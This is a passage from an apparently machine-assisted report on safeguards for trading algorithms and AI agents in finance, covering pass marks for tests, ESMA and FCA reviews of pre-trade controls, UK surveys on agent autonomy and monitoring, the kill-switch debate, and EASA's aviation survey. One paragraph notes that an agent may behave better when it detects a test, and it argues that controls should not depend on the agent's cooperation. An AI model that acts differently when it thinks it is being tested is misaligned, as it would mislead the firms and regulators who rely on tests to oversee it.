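Some failures appear only when several firms stop trading at the same time, for instance when most dealers in a bond rely on the same model. A joint test would have to measure whether customers could still buy and sell, and how the dealers resumed trading, because several agents returning at once with the same view of the market could cause the same failure again.

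Testers should write down the pass mark before they begin. For a trading firm, it might require that the exchange's own records show no live orders within two seconds of the command, that exposure never exceeds $25 million, and that staff can match up every half-finished hedge within ten minutes. For a control centre, it might require controllers to keep every aircraft separated for an hour after both computers stop, at the traffic level the centre normally accepts. Without a pass mark, people tend to accept whatever result they get, particularly when failing would delay a launch.

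An agent could also behave better if it detects that it is being tested, which is a good reason to make the simulated market as realistic as possible. In any case, the limits and the switch should work without the agent's cooperation. The simplest way to check this is to replace the agent with a program written to do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow.

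## Surveys and supervisory reviews of the controls in place

Regulators also learn about safeguards by sending firms questionnaires, reading internal documents and interviewing staff, which lets them cover firms that have never had a serious failure. These reviews provide good evidence that a control or policy exists but much weaker evidence that it would work. In April 2022, a month before a mistaken order from its London desk disrupted European markets, Citigroup could truthfully have reported that the desk had hard blocks, soft warnings and staff watching for alerts.

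### Pre-trade controls at European firms

After a mistaken Citigroup order set off a flash crash in May 2022, ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of EU investment firms. ESMA (2024) then launched a common supervisory action, in which national regulators examine the same subject together. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024), the regulators looked at how firms set their limits, used hard and soft blocks, and fitted the controls with credit and risk limits. They also covered monitoring, governance and the outsourcing of trading to countries outside the EU.

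In July 2025, ESMA announced the result of its review of pre-trade controls. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The article does not include the number of firms, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. EU law has required these controls since 2018, so any algorithmic trading firm without them was presumably breaking the law.

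Differences between firms can be appropriate. A firm dealing in rarely traded bonds, for example, should set wider price collars than one dealing in shares of the largest companies. The lack of robustness is more worrying, but ESMA left the details to its 2026 briefing, which sets out what supervisors should expect and gives no figure for how many firms fell short.

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, complied with it. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's internal gateway.

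Ten firms is a small sample. Even if the FCA had chosen them at random, finding adequate controls at all ten would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 26% of all such firms having inadequate controls. The FCA chose a mixture of large, medium and small firms and did not say that it chose them at random.

The review found more variation in the work that keeps controls effective. Some firms tested their algorithms against past market crises, others against invented ones or both, but at some firms the tests were too simple or covered too few scenarios. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. Some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls, and some firms had not recorded who was responsible for them. That matters because a threshold can stay too loose if nobody reviews it, as one of Citigroup's did for two years.

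The FCA based its conclusions on the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, a data request, and meetings. It did not report triggering any of the controls itself. It published no findings on kill switches or on algorithms that use machine learning, so the review is evidence about pre-trade controls on algorithmic trading in general.

The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make the required progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. It had made no further data requests between the review and that reply in September 2025, but it had published its findings only weeks earlier.

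### How many firms use AI agents

The fullest recent figures on AI come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers to the survey's more detailed questions about agents from the 105 firms that completed it in full. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

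| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act on their own, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A firm can appear in several rows. It would be accurate to report either that 80% of these firms use AI agents or that 2% let agents work with broad autonomy, but the two figures give very different impressions. The first row includes tools that only make recommendations, which many people would not call agents. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types.

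No more than 9% of firms, or about nine, used agents to execute trades or planned to within the coming year. The figure was also at most 9% for each of two other uses, starting payments and approving outcomes for customers. This fits the view of practitioners at the Financial Markets Standards Board that advanced AI in wholesale markets is at an early stage. The survey is a useful check on that view because the regulators publish combined results, which gives a firm less reason to hide an agent than it would have in public. Firms may still have held back, though, because they were answering their own supervisors.

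The figure for agents can be low even when AI has considerable influence on trading, because a firm whose AI models only produce signals for conventional algorithms can truthfully answer that no agent executes its trades.

The survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and firms with more AI may have been more willing to answer. If none of the 91 firms that did not complete the full survey had an agent, the share with one would fall from 80% to 43% of all respondents. The true figure is probably between the two, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe only the participants. It also warns against reading too much into the rise from 75% of firms using AI in 2024, because the respondents and questions changed.

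The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 55% of its 118 respondents' AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, not use cases, so the matching figures do not mean that autonomy stayed the same. For example, if every firm gave broad autonomy to one of its 50 AI use cases, the share would be 100% when counted by firm and 2% when counted by use case.

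The 2024 survey defined AI as machines that simulate human intelligence, including those that make decisions or solve problems that "previously required human intelligence". One firm could arguably count a hand-written algorithm that decides when to sell a share, while another with the same software might leave it out. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and has little in common with a chatbot.

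Few of those respondents were trading specialists. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118, and the other 31 were non-bank lenders, investment firms, brokers, exchanges and payment companies. Some of the banks trade heavily, but the overall percentages reflect banking and insurance more than trading.

International figures also depend on definitions. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises what appears to be the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. A headline that just over half of firms "use" agentic AI would therefore count many pilots. The firms past the pilot stage were probably mostly financial technology companies, using products built for well-defined,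 repeatable tasks.

### How well firms know and monitor their AI

In 2024, 34% of firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood their AI, while 46% said they understood it only partially. The Bank attributed this gap in understanding largely to models from outside suppliers. The claim of complete understanding is surprising, since even the developers of large neural networks cannot fully explain what the networks output. Some firms may have meant that they knew what data a model used and what it was for, and others may have had only simple models.

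Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did for AI from suppliers. For the supplied systems most important to their business, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024.

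Although 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. A review before launch can go out of date as soon as a supplier updates its model, even if the firm has changed nothing.

Firms also say they need more monitoring. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that the traditional way of validating a model, by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not last as AI became more complex. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The survey suggests that a year later many firms still had more to do.

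A firm also needs a fallback in case it has to stop using a supplier's AI. Three companies accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with providers of AI models, and three accounted for 79% of those with cloud and computing providers. Firms considered many of the cloud relationships both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, and an untested plan may not work when it is needed.

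IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which the research company FT Longitude conducted with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. In the survey, 42% said their banks had no defined kill switch for AI models that crossed preset boundaries. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, the gradual change that can make a model less accurate. SAS sells software for governing AI, so it benefits from a finding that banks need more of it.

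The survey concerned credit, treasury and risk decisions, where a kill switch turns off a model. A trading firm's kill switch cancels its orders, and the law requires one, so the 42% is not a valid estimate of how many trading firms lack this control. The answers also don't cover how long a shutdown takes or what takes over the model's work afterwards.

The FCA's observations contain fewer figures but come from watching firms test their systems. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, which The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) summarises. The regulator expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and know when they depend on a single model. Some firms had added governance only after deploying their AI, or had failed to adapt their monitoring as systems changed.

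Better evidence may come from incident reports. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could record whether a safeguard worked when needed, including when it prevented a loss. Firms would have to report consistently, though, because a firm with good monitoring will find more near misses and could look less safe than one that does no monitoring.

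### The debate over kill switches

The AI Consortium, an expert group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed safeguards on 9 February 2026. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) list 22 members present, from banks, technology companies and universities. Members gave their own views, which the Bank did not attribute to individuals. These views are expert opinion and are not based on any test or count.

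Members said that AI agents may shorten the time between decision and action "in ways that challenge" kill switches and circuit breakers. Speed alone is an old problem, since Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second in 2012. An agent built on a language model will often be slower, but it can do the reading and planning that used to take a trader an hour, during which a colleague might have objected. That would leave less time to use a kill switch that depends on somebody raising a concern and a manager agreeing.

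Some members worried instead that a working kill switch could cause harm, for example by shutting off a system and impeding payments across the financial system. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud and switches it off after it starts approving suspicious ones. If no payment can leave without screening, and the bank handles 50 a second, a ten-minute shutdown delays 30,000 payments. If the bank lets them all through unscreened, criminals have ten minutes to exploit the gap. Payments therefore need a fail-operational design, such as simple rules that hold large transfers to new recipients and let the rest continue.

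Other members doubted that AI creates new dangers in markets and asked the group to consider how its scenarios differed from ordinary algorithmic trading. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, made a related argument in a speech that November, saying that delegating decisions to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own was an old problem. He did not call for new regulations.

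The reply in February was that AI brings effects of scale and non-determinism, meaning that a system can respond differently to the same input. Non-determinism makes testing harder. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 50, a firm that runs the test ten times has an 82% chance of missing it. Non-determinism makes little difference to pre-trade controls, which work the same way whatever produced the order.

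The sceptics are probably right about checks on single orders, but the members who answered them have a stronger case on testing and how whole markets behave. Scale matters because many firms may depend on the same few suppliers. Another workshop in the consortium warned that shared dependencies could make firms fail together even when their AI models differ. Conventional trading firms can also share data feeds and cloud providers, so the difference is one of degree, and neither side gave figures for its size.

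Members also suggested that firms might need predefined circuit breakers for their riskiest uses of AI. Several doubted that a human in the loop would be enough as systems became more complex. One thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual parts in real time, rather than its outputs. In October's survey, only around half of firms reported any ongoing monitoring.

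### What aviation professionals think

The most relevant aviation survey, EASA (2025), measured attitudes to AI. It asked aviation professionals across Europe about eight hypothetical uses and reported an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, the midpoint was 4, so the average respondent was only slightly in favour. EASA's announcement does not give the number of respondents, so it is hard to know how precise the average is.

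About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. This figure doesn't show how common opposition to each scenario was. It would be about the same if 13% of respondents rejected each scenario, independently of the others, or if two-thirds rejected all eight. An average of 4.4 makes the second pattern unlikely, but the results for each scenario are much more useful to a designer than the total.

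Respondents worried about data protection, accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance. They also worried that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks. The experiments on air traffic control give some support to this last concern, because people with better manual skills stepped in faster when automation failed. The survey did not measure skills, and its scenarios were imaginary, so respondents had no experience with the systems they were judging.

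In EASA's survey, a strong majority of respondents wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities. EASA has an interest in this result because it would do part of the supervision, but the result is unsurprising from people in such a heavily regulated industry.

Surveys of attitudes to AI also do not show whether a control centre could manage without its computers. To judge that, an inspector would need to know how many flights its staff can handle by hand, when they last practised, and whether each backup has carried live traffic. A list of equipment is not enough, since the Philadelphia facility that lost its communications in September 2026 nominally had two backups.
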